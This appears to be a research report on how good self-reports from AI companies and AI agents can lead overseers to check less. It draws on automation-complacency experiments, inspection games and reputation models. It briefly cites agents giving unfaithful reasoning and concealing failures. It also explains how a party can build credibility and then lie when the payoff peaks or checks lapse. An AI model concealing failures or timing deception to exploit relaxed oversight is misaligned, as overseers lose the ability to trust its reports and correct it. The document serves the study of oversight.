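# When trust earned through good reporting erodes the vigilance of AI overseers

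## What does it mean for good reporting to weaken oversight?

People who oversee AI companies and AI systems get much of their information from those same companies and systems. A company writes up its own safety tests for a regulator. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks with little human direction, summarizes its own work for the user. If these self-reports are clear, and the first few prove accurate when someone checks them, the overseer has a reason to trust the next one. This trust saves a lot of effort, but it may also lead the overseer to check less than the risk warrants. Researchers have looked for that effect among pilots, auditors, regulators and, more recently, people who supervise AI agents.

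Suppose an outside evaluator reviews an AI company's safety testing, and the company sends her a monthly report for a year. The reports are good, and they admit failures. In February, for example, the company writes that a filter let through a class of dangerous requests and explains how it fixed the problem. For the first three months, the evaluator checks each report against the test logs, and every figure matches. From April on, she reads the reports without checking the logs.

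We can't yet tell whether she did anything wrong, because the number of logs she opened would be the same in several different situations. Maybe the company tests carefully, the logs would have matched all year, and she spent the hours on a part of the business that worried her more. Maybe the company switched to an easier test in August and kept the old description, and she would have seen the switch in the logs. Or maybe she never formed much of a view about the company's honesty, because she had forty reports to get through and the logs were tedious.

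### Overseeing companies and overseeing AI systems

The evaluator shares the job of overseeing companies with auditors, regulators, embedded evaluators and board members, including those on the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. What all these overseers see depends a good deal on the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments rest on public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers who do open their private records can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

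The same proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can support, which depends largely on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the lower grades, the auditor relies on what the company supplies. The auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest grade, and Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at that grade.

The overseer of an AI system is often its user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that someone using an agent must pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences. Much of her information comes from text the agent wrote, such as a plan, a running explanation or a closing summary. That text can mislead her, and the paper cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions,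 or reports that concealed failures. It also cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reviews another AI system's actions or reasoning and blocks or flags some of them. It works from similar material. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, lists five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its written chain of reasoning, its internal activations, its memory architecture, and training that aims to make it honest. The behaviour and written reasoning are the model's own output, and honesty training is meant to make its statements worth believing. The report concludes that these foundations will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

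In both settings, the overseer can check some evidence that the overseen party didn't write. The evaluator has logs, and the user can open the files that the agent changed. But reading the self-report takes less effort than opening the records, so people turn to it first. The settings differ in how often the overseer has something to review. A company may send a dozen long reports a year to someone who knows its managers by name, whereas an agent may ask a user for approval a hundred times in a day. Personal trust probably matters more in the first relationship, and tiredness in the second.

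### Trust, reliance and vigilance

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later researchers still build on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. The review treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that people also rely on current AI systems to save time, to cut their workload or to find out what the systems can do.

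Earned trust is narrower than trust in general. It is the expectation, based on past reports and dealings, that the overseen party is competent and honest. A party can have one of these qualities without the other. An honest company, for example, may run a bad test and report the result faithfully.

Vigilance is the active search for evidence that could show a report or output to be wrong. Measuring it means recording what the overseer checks and what she finds, not how careful she feels. An overseer can rely on a report and still be vigilant about it. The evaluator could act on a report on Monday because a decision was due, then open the logs on Tuesday to check it.

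So an overseer can trust someone and still check their work, or stop checking it without trusting them. Auditors have a professional duty to check even people they trust. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines professional scepticism in *AS 1000* (2024) as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. An auditor must not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest, and must not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. International standards let auditors give more weight to experience. Under the general standard ISA 200, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, reproduces in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*, auditors need not disregard managers' past honesty, but believing managers are honest doesn't excuse auditors from scepticism.

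Standard-setters evidently find that balance hard to keep. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, for audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to its *Professional skepticism* page. The board reports in its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) that it removed language that could undermine scepticism. According to Ciferi's comparison of the old and new texts, one of the deletions was a reference to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty and integrity. The deletion suggests what worried the board, but it isn't evidence that auditors had become less sceptical.

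The opposite case, distrust without checking, is common enough in ordinary work. A programmer may think her coding agent is sloppy and still accept its changes without checking them because the release is an hour away. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. They surveyed 475 people online and developed two scales, one for attitudes to easing workload with automation and one for attitudes to monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale was related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations (a correlation of magnitude 0.42), and it added predictive power beyond a general tendency to trust machines. Imagined checking is weak evidence about real checking, but the result gives some reason not to use a trust questionnaire to measure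 vigilance.

Trust may also change how people check an agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but users also interrupted because the agent was slow or because they had enough to continue on their own, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

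### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants because past performance has been good. Nobody can therefore call an overseer complacent without some idea of how much checking the risk does warrant. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies such a standard for one flight-simulator task by calculating an optimal pattern of attention and comparing it with what participants did. Formal models of inspection supply standards for other kinds of oversight. An accident is a poor substitute for a standard because, as Merritt and colleagues remark, it is circular to infer complacency only from the errors that complacency is supposed to explain. The evaluator could be complacent about a company that happens to make no mistakes, and she could also check as much as she should and still miss a mistake.

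Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice or output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people discount information that contradicts the machine. It says a user may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or may act on incorrect advice. Suppose a programmer asks an agent whether some code is secure, gets a yes, and ships the code with a warning from another tool still on the screen. She has shown automation bias, even if this is her first day with the agent and it has no record that could have made her complacent.

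Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but this may not be enough, since a person can be aware of the tendency and still not check the logs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

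### Why an overseer checks less

The three versions of the evaluator's year correspond to three reasons for a fall in checking: justified confidence, misplaced confidence, and fatigue or habit.

A good record ought to produce justified confidence. Nobody can check everything, and Lee and See describe trust as replacing supervision where direct observation is impractical. If the company's reports have proved accurate, its fault rate is low and a missed fault would do little harm, the evaluator should open fewer logs. An overseer who ignored a good record altogether would waste effort that would be more useful for checking another company.

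Confidence is misplaced when it exceeds what the overseen party's actual performance supports. Lee and See call this overtrust, and they distinguish several ways trust can be poorly matched to what is trusted. An overseer's trust may barely change when performance changes a lot. It may also lack specificity, so that trust in one function spreads to others. For example, an evaluator may come to trust a company because it reports candidly on cyberattack risks, then extend that trust to its reports on biological risks, which a different team writes. She may also carry her trust in an old model over to a new one. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

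Whether confidence is misplaced depends on the consequences of failure as well as its probability. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. An operator who puts that chance at zero is very nearly right, and the error would hardly matter if a failure meant a jammed printer, but it matters in an airliner, where a failure could kill people.

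Fatigue and habit can make people less vigilant even when trust plays no part. In the experiment reported in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants watched for targets in blocks of 110 seconds. When there were 16 targets a block, the share that participants missed fell from 29% to about 17%. When there were only two, it rose from 40% to as much as 76% by the end. With so few targets, the figure for any one block is unreliable, but the rise over the whole session was clear. This decline came from the rarity of the targets and the length of the session, since participants had no reports or past conduct on which to base trust.

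Something similar seems to happen to people who approve an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. If users approved requests because they trusted the agent in general, one would expect them to accept more of its plans. Habit explains the difference better, but not with certainty, because most permission requests are for safe, routine commands that deserve approval, and a user may reject a plan simply because she wants something else built. The figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic published them to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

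Asking what would make an evaluator resume checking helps distinguish tiredness from confidence. A confident evaluator would go straight back to the logs after learning that the company had falsified a report, while a tired one might need a shorter list or a week off. This test won't separate justified from misplaced confidence, because an evaluator with either kind of confidence would react to the news. Separating those requires an independent estimate of how often the reports are wrong and how much harm an error would do. An evaluator can also be both confident and tired, since three months of matching figures are reassuring but dull to check.

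### From good reports to missed faults

The claim that good reporting weakens oversight combines three causal claims: good reports raise overseers' trust, trust makes them check less, and less checking lets more faults through. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true, and most studies test only one.

Research on automation offers a version of the first two links. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 paper on driving automation, describes a loop in which a driver's trust follows the car's perceived performance and then shapes reliance, including how far the driver stops monitoring the road. But the driver watches the car perform, while the evaluator mostly reads about performance, and a company can write a good report about poor work. Experiments with reliable machines therefore apply to good reporting only to the extent that a good report affects people the way good performance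 does, which needs separate evidence. A survey in which readers find a clear report more credible would be evidence that reports affect trust, but not that those readers go on to check less.

Low checking can lead to trust, so finding the two together doesn't show that trust caused the low checking. For example, an overseer who is short of time may check little, find nothing wrong as a result, and tell a researcher that she trusts the company. The cleanest way to test whether trust reduces checking is to give some overseers, chosen at random, a reason to trust the company and then compare how many items each group opens.

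Less checking doesn't cause more missed faults if the abandoned checks would never have found anything, or if the overseer moved her effort somewhere better. To tell whether it did, researchers need to know how many faults there were to catch. One method is to hide known errors, called seeded faults, among real work and count how many the reviewers miss. But a company that notices nobody is opening its logs may grow careless, and seeded faults can't measure the real errors that follow.

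Good reporting also helps oversight. In February the company told the evaluator about a failure that she might never have found in the logs. An overseer who receives candid reports may know about more faults than a suspicious one who receives none, even after she has stopped checking. But she no longer finds the faults that the company has missed or chosen to leave out, which are the ones an outside overseer is needed to find.

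## When is it reasonable to check less after a good record?

An overseer should check a report when the check is worth more than the resources it takes. The value of a check is the probability of an unreported fault, times the chance that the check would find it, times the loss that finding it would prevent. A good record lowers the probability of such a fault, so it is reasonable to check somewhat less.

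Suppose reviewing one month's logs takes $1,000 of the evaluator's time. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company conceals problems. If it does, there is a problem to find every month, the logs would expose it 30% of the time, and exposing it would avoid a $100,000 loss. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.30 × $100,000, or $3,000, so she should review the logs. She can stop once the chance of concealment falls below about 3.3%, because the check is then worth less than the $1,000 it costs. How quickly a good record lowers the chance that far depends on what the record contains.

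### Clean reports and passed checks

Suppose a company's record consists only of clean reports, meaning those with no serious problem in them. Honest companies have bad months, so assume they send a clean report 95% of the time. Concealing companies can't hide everything, so assume they send one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each clean report multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after twelve clean reports they are 1/9 × 0.947¹², or about 0.058, which is a probability of about 5.5%. The evaluator still can't stop checking after a full year of clean reports, because concealing companies send them nearly as often as honest ones do.

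Checks lower the probability of concealment much more. Suppose she opens the logs every month for a year, the twelve checks are independent, each has a 30% chance of exposing a concealer, and none would wrongly accuse an honest company. An honest company always passes and a concealer passes 70% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.7. Twelve passes lower the probability of concealment to about 0.15%. Four lower it to 2.6%, which is already below her stopping point. The evaluator who stopped checking after three months of matching figures was at 3.7%, so on these numbers she stopped slightly too soon.

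A run of clean reports can even be evidence that a company is concealing failures. The company that reported its broken filter in February was behaving as an honest company should. Suppose honest companies admit a serious failure in one month out of five, and concealers in one out of twenty. Twelve clean monthly reports in a row then raise the probability of concealment from 10% to about 47%. An overseer who finds such a run reassuring is assuming that honest companies rarely have serious failures to admit, which seems doubtful for safety tests of new AI models.

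The figure of 0.15% also depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose one concealer in five can doctor its logs so well that no reading of them would expose it. After twelve passes, the chance of concealment would still be 2.3%, and a hundred more would hardly lower it, because the only concealers left are those this kind of check can't catch. At that point the evaluator would learn more from rerunning one of the company's tests than from reading another month of logs.

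Companies also change. Suppose an honest company has a 1% chance each month of starting to conceal, perhaps because a new manager arrives or a competitor pulls ahead. After twelve passed checks, the evaluator stops opening the logs and only reads the reports, which remain clean. By the fourth month the chance of concealment is above 3.3% again, and after a year it is about 8%, not far from where she began. She will not notice the increase, because she is no longer checking and the record looks as good as ever. The checking rule counts only the fault that a check might catch today. But a check also helps the overseer decide how much to check next month, so she should check somewhat more than the rule implies.

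A good record on small matters is also weak evidence about rare, large ones. A company that has a fault in one month out of five, on average, can still go twelve months without one. If the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand each month, a company will get through the year without one 98.8% of the time, so a clean year barely distinguishes it from a company ten times as safe. The size of the possible loss matters too. If the evaluator's check could avert a loss of $10 million, it would still be worth about $4,600 after twelve passes, and she should keep paying $1,000 for it.

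### The inspection game

So far the evaluator has only had to find out whether the company is honest, but a company may also decide how to behave after working out how often she checks. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. In the simplest version, a company that violates a rule gains g if nobody sees it and loses F if the overseer catches it. An inspection costs the overseer c and averts a loss of L, where L is larger than c.

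| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Overseer loses c; company gets 0 | Both get 0 |
| Company violates | Overseer loses c; company loses F | Overseer loses L; company gains g |

No fixed choice is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the company complies and she would do better to stop, but if she never inspects, the company violates and she would do better to start. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both act unpredictably. If the overseer inspects at rate p, a violation is worth (1 − p)g − pF to the company and compliance is worth nothing, so the company is indifferent when p = g/(g + F). If the company violates at rate q, an inspection averts an expected loss of qL, so the overseer is indifferent when q = c/L.

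Suppose the company saves $20,000 by running an easier test and loses $180,000 if the evaluator catches it. The equilibrium inspection rate is then 10%. If an inspection costs $1,000 and a missed violation causes a loss of $100,000, the equilibrium violation rate is 1%. If each inspection finds a violation only 30% of the time, the inspection rate rises to 33% and the violation rate to 3.3%, the same rate at which the evaluator could stop checking in the earlier example. Oddly, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but doesn't change the violation rate, whereas cheaper inspections reduce violations.

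In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) applied the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The equilibrium rate of checking is the fare divided by the fine, and the actual figures roughly matched it. In theory, fines should also just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half. Random checks don't deter people who can see them coming, and Avenhaus thinks fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away.

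Suppose the evaluator tells the company in April that it has earned her trust and she won't be opening the logs. A company that is honest by conviction will carry on as before, but any other company can take the $20,000 at no risk. The same is true if she announces nothing but the company can see from its own access records that nobody has opened the logs since March. If she had instead cut her checks from every month to slightly more than one month in ten, chosen at random, she would have saved nearly all of the effort and kept the deterrent. She would need to check one month in three if her checks find only 30% of violations. A good record does not justify checking less often than the deterrent requires, unless she is confident that the company would behave well with nobody watching.

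An overseer who can commit to such a rate does better than one who decides each month whether to inspect. In the equilibrium of the simple game, the evaluator loses an average of $1,000 a month to inspections or damage. If she publicly commits to a rate just above 10%, the company complies and she pays only about $100 a month. *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls this inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, it can bring about full compliance even when inspections sometimes raise false alarms and some violations would otherwise persist.

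This commitment is hard to keep. Once the company complies, every inspection comes back clean, and each one looks like a waste of $1,000. A conscientious evaluator with other companies to oversee will be tempted to skip a month, then another. Her reasoning about any single month is sound, but the company complies only because it expects her to keep inspecting anyway.

### Lighter inspection as a reward

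A regulator can also use trust as an incentive by inspecting firms with good records less often. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) analyses a scheme that Harrington proposed in 1988. The regulator sorts firms into a lightly inspected group and a target group with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught in violation moves to the target group and leaves only by passing an inspection. The prospect of leaving can persuade a firm to comply even when complying costs more than the expected fine, so the regulator gets more compliance from each inspection.

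But in that scheme the firm complies while in the target group and violates once it returns to the trusted group. In Friesen's cheaper version, the regulator moves firms into the target group at random and never inspects the trusted group, and the firms there violate the whole time. Targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because the expected penalty must then exceed the cost of complying even in the trusted group. A water regulator might reasonably accept that some firms will exceed a limit some of the time, but it would be a bad idea for an AI company to accept occasional failures in its safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon.

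A regulator doesn't have to spend much to keep up a threat against well-behaved firms because, as Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out, it seldom has to carry the threat out. In *When Threats Become Credible*, Blundell (2019) found that all of Florida's plants complied better after the state raised penalties for those with priority violations.

### Building credit in order to spend it

In the simple inspection game, the two sides meet once, or meet repeatedly without remembering. A company that expects to deal with an overseer for years can also behave well now so that she will believe it later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a party whose motives are uncertain. That party can show its reliability only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An insincere party can do this too,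 reporting truthfully to gain trust and then lying when the gain is large enough.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a five-period example of the same idea. A board can hire a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it each period, or an abler one, who is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the abler candidate shares its preferences, so for a single period it would choose the safe one. Over five periods it can do better by hiring the abler candidate, because even if he dislikes the board's policy, he will follow it for the first three periods to keep the job. In the fourth he follows it half the time, and in the fifth he does what he wants.

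The board's belief is still one in three after the third period. Both types of candidate have behaved identically, so the board has learned nothing from three perfect periods about which type it hired. Good conduct becomes informative only in the fourth period, when a candidate of the wrong type might have revealed his type, and even then it raises the board's belief only to one half. In the Bayesian example, the evaluator learned from each passed check because concealers concealed every month. If a party is saving its concealment for later, twelve passed checks may be no more informative than three.

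The board still benefits from this arrangement. It gets three good periods, and perhaps a fourth, from someone who would have served it badly if he had no reputation to protect. Likewise, overseers benefit from ten years in which a company conceals nothing, even if its motive is to be trusted in the eleventh. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the company could gain more from a single lie than from continued trust, for example just before it releases an important model or when it expects the relationship to end anyway.

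People seem poor at anticipating that moment. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) ran a version of Sobel's game with 417 participants, mostly students in Paris. In each of twenty periods, a sender told a receiver whether a hidden number was 0 or 1, and the receiver estimated the number and then learned it. In the standard sessions, one sender in five was a computer that never lied, and the human senders profited from the receivers' errors. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

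About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth period, twice the share that standard theory predicts. They earned 361 points over the first five periods, while senders who had lied earlier earned 292. Among receivers who had seen no lie so far, 57% kept increasing their trust through the fifth period, and only 24% turned cautious when the stakes rose. These receivers had checked every earlier message at no cost, but the checks didn't protect them from a later lie.

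The receivers in the standard sessions did not know that the human senders gained from misleading them. In sessions where the receivers did know, the tactic still gave senders an advantage in the first two rounds of play, but not from the third onward. Overseers may therefore learn to expect a well-timed lie if they see several, but an overseer of AI companies may see only one.

### Trust as reduced checking

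Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, asked which habits of checking would survive if people copied whoever did best. They define trust as checking less often after good behaviour, and study it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Players must give up some of their payoff to check what the other did. A tit-for-tat player checks every round and copies the other's last move. A truster does the same until the other's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by three, and then checks only one round in four, at random. If she finds cheating, she goes back to checking every round. An exploiter cooperates until the truster starts checking less, and then cheats.

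In simulations, trusters were the most common type as long as each check reduced their payoff by no more than about 30% of what a round of mutual cooperation earned. After an exploiter stops cooperating, a truster who checks one round in four keeps cooperating for four rounds on average before she finds out, compared with twenty rounds if she checks one in twenty. An intermediate rate is therefore best unless checking has no effect on the payoff. When checks reduced the payoff only slightly and trusters rarely made them, the presence of trust-based players reduced cooperation overall. If relationships lasted about 20 rounds and each round was very important, exploiters took over, because a single betrayal gained them more than they could lose in the remaining rounds. In longer relationships, trusters did well even at high stakes.

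The result supports checking less but never stopping, and it gives a reason to be more careful when much is at stake and the relationship is short. It rests on some generous assumptions, such as that every check reveals the truth, which reading a company's logs can't guarantee. The model also assumes that the exploiter knows exactly when the truster will relax, which puts the truster at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues call this the worst case and advise trusters not to reveal their threshold. They offer the model as a source of hypotheses about how people will behave, not as evidence of how they actually behave.

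Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extend the model to other games and let players make honest mistakes. Trust then has a further benefit. Two tit-for-tat players stop cooperating after the first mistake, whereas a truster often doesn't notice it, and cooperation resumes. Business partners may well be better off overlooking such mistakes. But an overseer may have been hired to find them, so this argument for trust applies poorly to oversight.

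*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a model closer to AI oversight, in which users are paired with developers. Developers build either safe systems, at extra cost, or unsafe ones, which incur a penalty. Users can always adopt a system, never adopt it, or decide based on what they find when they check. The model settles into one of three states: users avoid unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. The last state requires that the penalty exceed the cost of safety and that the cost of checking be low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

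Their payoffs show how a good record can lead users to stop the checks that helped maintain it. When all developers are safe, a user who never checks does better than one who does, by the cost of checking. Other users copy her until nobody checks. An unsafe developer, which would have lost its customers after one round when users checked, now keeps them, and the penalty is the only remaining deterrent. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, developers switch to unsafe systems. No user has made a mistake, since each was right that her own checks found nothing.

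Bashir and colleagues probably understate the risk of trusting. In their game, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, so none builds trust and then exploits it, and a user who relaxes after several good rounds is never harmed by it. They also treat the penalty as a fixed part of the game that falls on every unsafe developer whose system a user adopts, as if a regulator caught them all, whereas real regulators have to decide whether to check.

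### Who keeps the regulator checking?

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators who can save money by not enforcing the rules. In their basic model, regulators always gain by not enforcing, however severe the penalty for developers, because they receive the same funding either way. Adding a reward for each unsafe developer a regulator catches produces some safe development if the AI is not too risky for users. But regulators earn less from these rewards as developers become safer, and when all developers are safe, enforcement again only costs them money.

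Their other remedy lets users see how well a regulator does its job and refuse AI systems that a lax one oversees. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt the AI, so a lax regulator loses its income. Regulators therefore have a reason to stay strict even when every developer is safe, provided enforcement costs less than the funding it protects. The remedy assumes that users can tell a strict regulator from a lax one, which is hard when neither reports violations.

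Private auditors face the same problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. If the government pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies, and companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, then good auditors catch nobody, earn nothing extra and stop investing. Bova recommends paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. Auditors then earn as much when they find nothing wrong as when they catch an unsafe company, and have a reason to look hard either way. The scheme works only if the government also keeps checking and can find some of the missed faults itself.

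## Do people watch a machine less once it has proved reliable?

The inspection models assume that an overseer chooses how often to check and then checks that often. Psychologists have studied how people actually monitor a machine that usually works, and much of that research goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In that study, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and monitor a set of gauges. An automated system also monitored the gauges, and the study tested whether people would notice the faults it missed.

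### A steady machine and an unsteady one

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe more fully what seems to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of four gauges drifted out of its normal range. Usually the automation caught the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Participants got feedback when they caught a fault, but when they missed one, the gauge just went back to normal.

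In one group, the automation's reliability never changed. For half of this constant group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for the other half it caught nine. In the second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. On average, both groups therefore had the same number of faults to catch themselves. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

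During the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, the group with changing reliability did better, and the gap widened over the two hours. After the fourth ten-minute block, it caught more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total failure. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group. The 1993 paper also reports substantially worse detection under constant reliability after about 20 minutes.

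The researchers had expected this because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. Someone forms a view of a device when she first uses it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. She has no reason to reconsider it if the automation performs the same way every time, but she does if its performance varies.

Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven of 16 faults monitored it about as poorly as people whose automation missed two. If participants had been adjusting their checks to the machine's record, those with the worse machine should have kept watching. The experiment is therefore better evidence that steady performance weakens monitoring than that good performance does. But each half of the constant group probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily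 have missed a moderate difference.

### Why competing tasks matter

The 1993 paper also reports that when monitoring the gauges was their only job, participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently, regardless of whether its reliability was constant or changing. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency as something that appears when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

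The automated task loses that competition because a participant quickly learns the effects of neglecting the joystick but hardly learns the effects of neglecting the gauges. When she neglects the joystick, she sees the target drift off at once. Usually nothing happens when she neglects the gauges, because the automation deals with most faults and the rest disappear after ten seconds.

The review found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits the 1992 results, in which the gap between the groups grew with more time using the automation. Practice is only one kind of training, though, so these findings don't rule out other kinds. The review also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may add little if both defer to the same machine.

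### Losing attention and losing skill

An operator can fail to deal with a fault because she didn't notice it, or because she noticed it and no longer knew what to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both problems in industrial plants and flight decks a decade before the experiment on complacency. Its central irony is that automating a process makes the human contribution more important. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator the hardest part of the job, which is to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

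Bainbridge thought that people were badly suited to monitoring machines and, citing earlier vigilance studies, wrote that they can watch a source on which very little happens effectively for only about half an hour. An operator will not monitor automation well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers had also tried making operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The good detection in the 1993 single-task condition doesn't refute Bainbridge's view, since the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and failures were probably more frequent than in a well-run plant.

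Bainbridge argued that operators' skills also decay without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice when taking over, at a moment when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. The first generation of monitors had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never acquire the skills that automation still depended on. The most successful systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

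The same distinction applies to the evaluator of an AI company. If she stops opening the logs, she has lost attention, which she can recover as soon as she opens them again. But if she returns to them after three years and can no longer tell a sound test from a rigged one, she has lost skill, which closer attention won't restore. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, also discuss the decay of critical skills separately from the loss of awareness of what a system is doing.

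*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines the second problem, or something close to it, at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they had become used to it. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

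The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors found advanced adenomas at almost exactly the same rate in both periods. The study was also observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics that winter. Three months seems a short time for people with decades of practice to lose a skill, and they may have kept it but searched less carefully when the AI was off.

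Either way, the main comparison doesn't measure how well doctors watched the AI, because the AI was off. To measure that, researchers would have to record which polyps the AI missed while it was on and count how many of them the doctors found. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports an overall detection rate of 25.3% with the AI on, but that figure doesn't separate the AI's contribution from the doctors'.

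Randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate, by 8.1 percentage points on average in a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Their own results also led the study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, to suggest that the unaided doctors in such trials may already have been doing worse than usual because they had been working with AI. If that is right, some of the apparent benefit of AI comes from a decline in how well doctors perform without it.

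### Is a missed fault proof of complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like the 1993 one could not show complacency by counting missed faults. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and it may be best to check a machine that rarely fails only occasionally. She will then miss some faults even if she checks it as often as she should.

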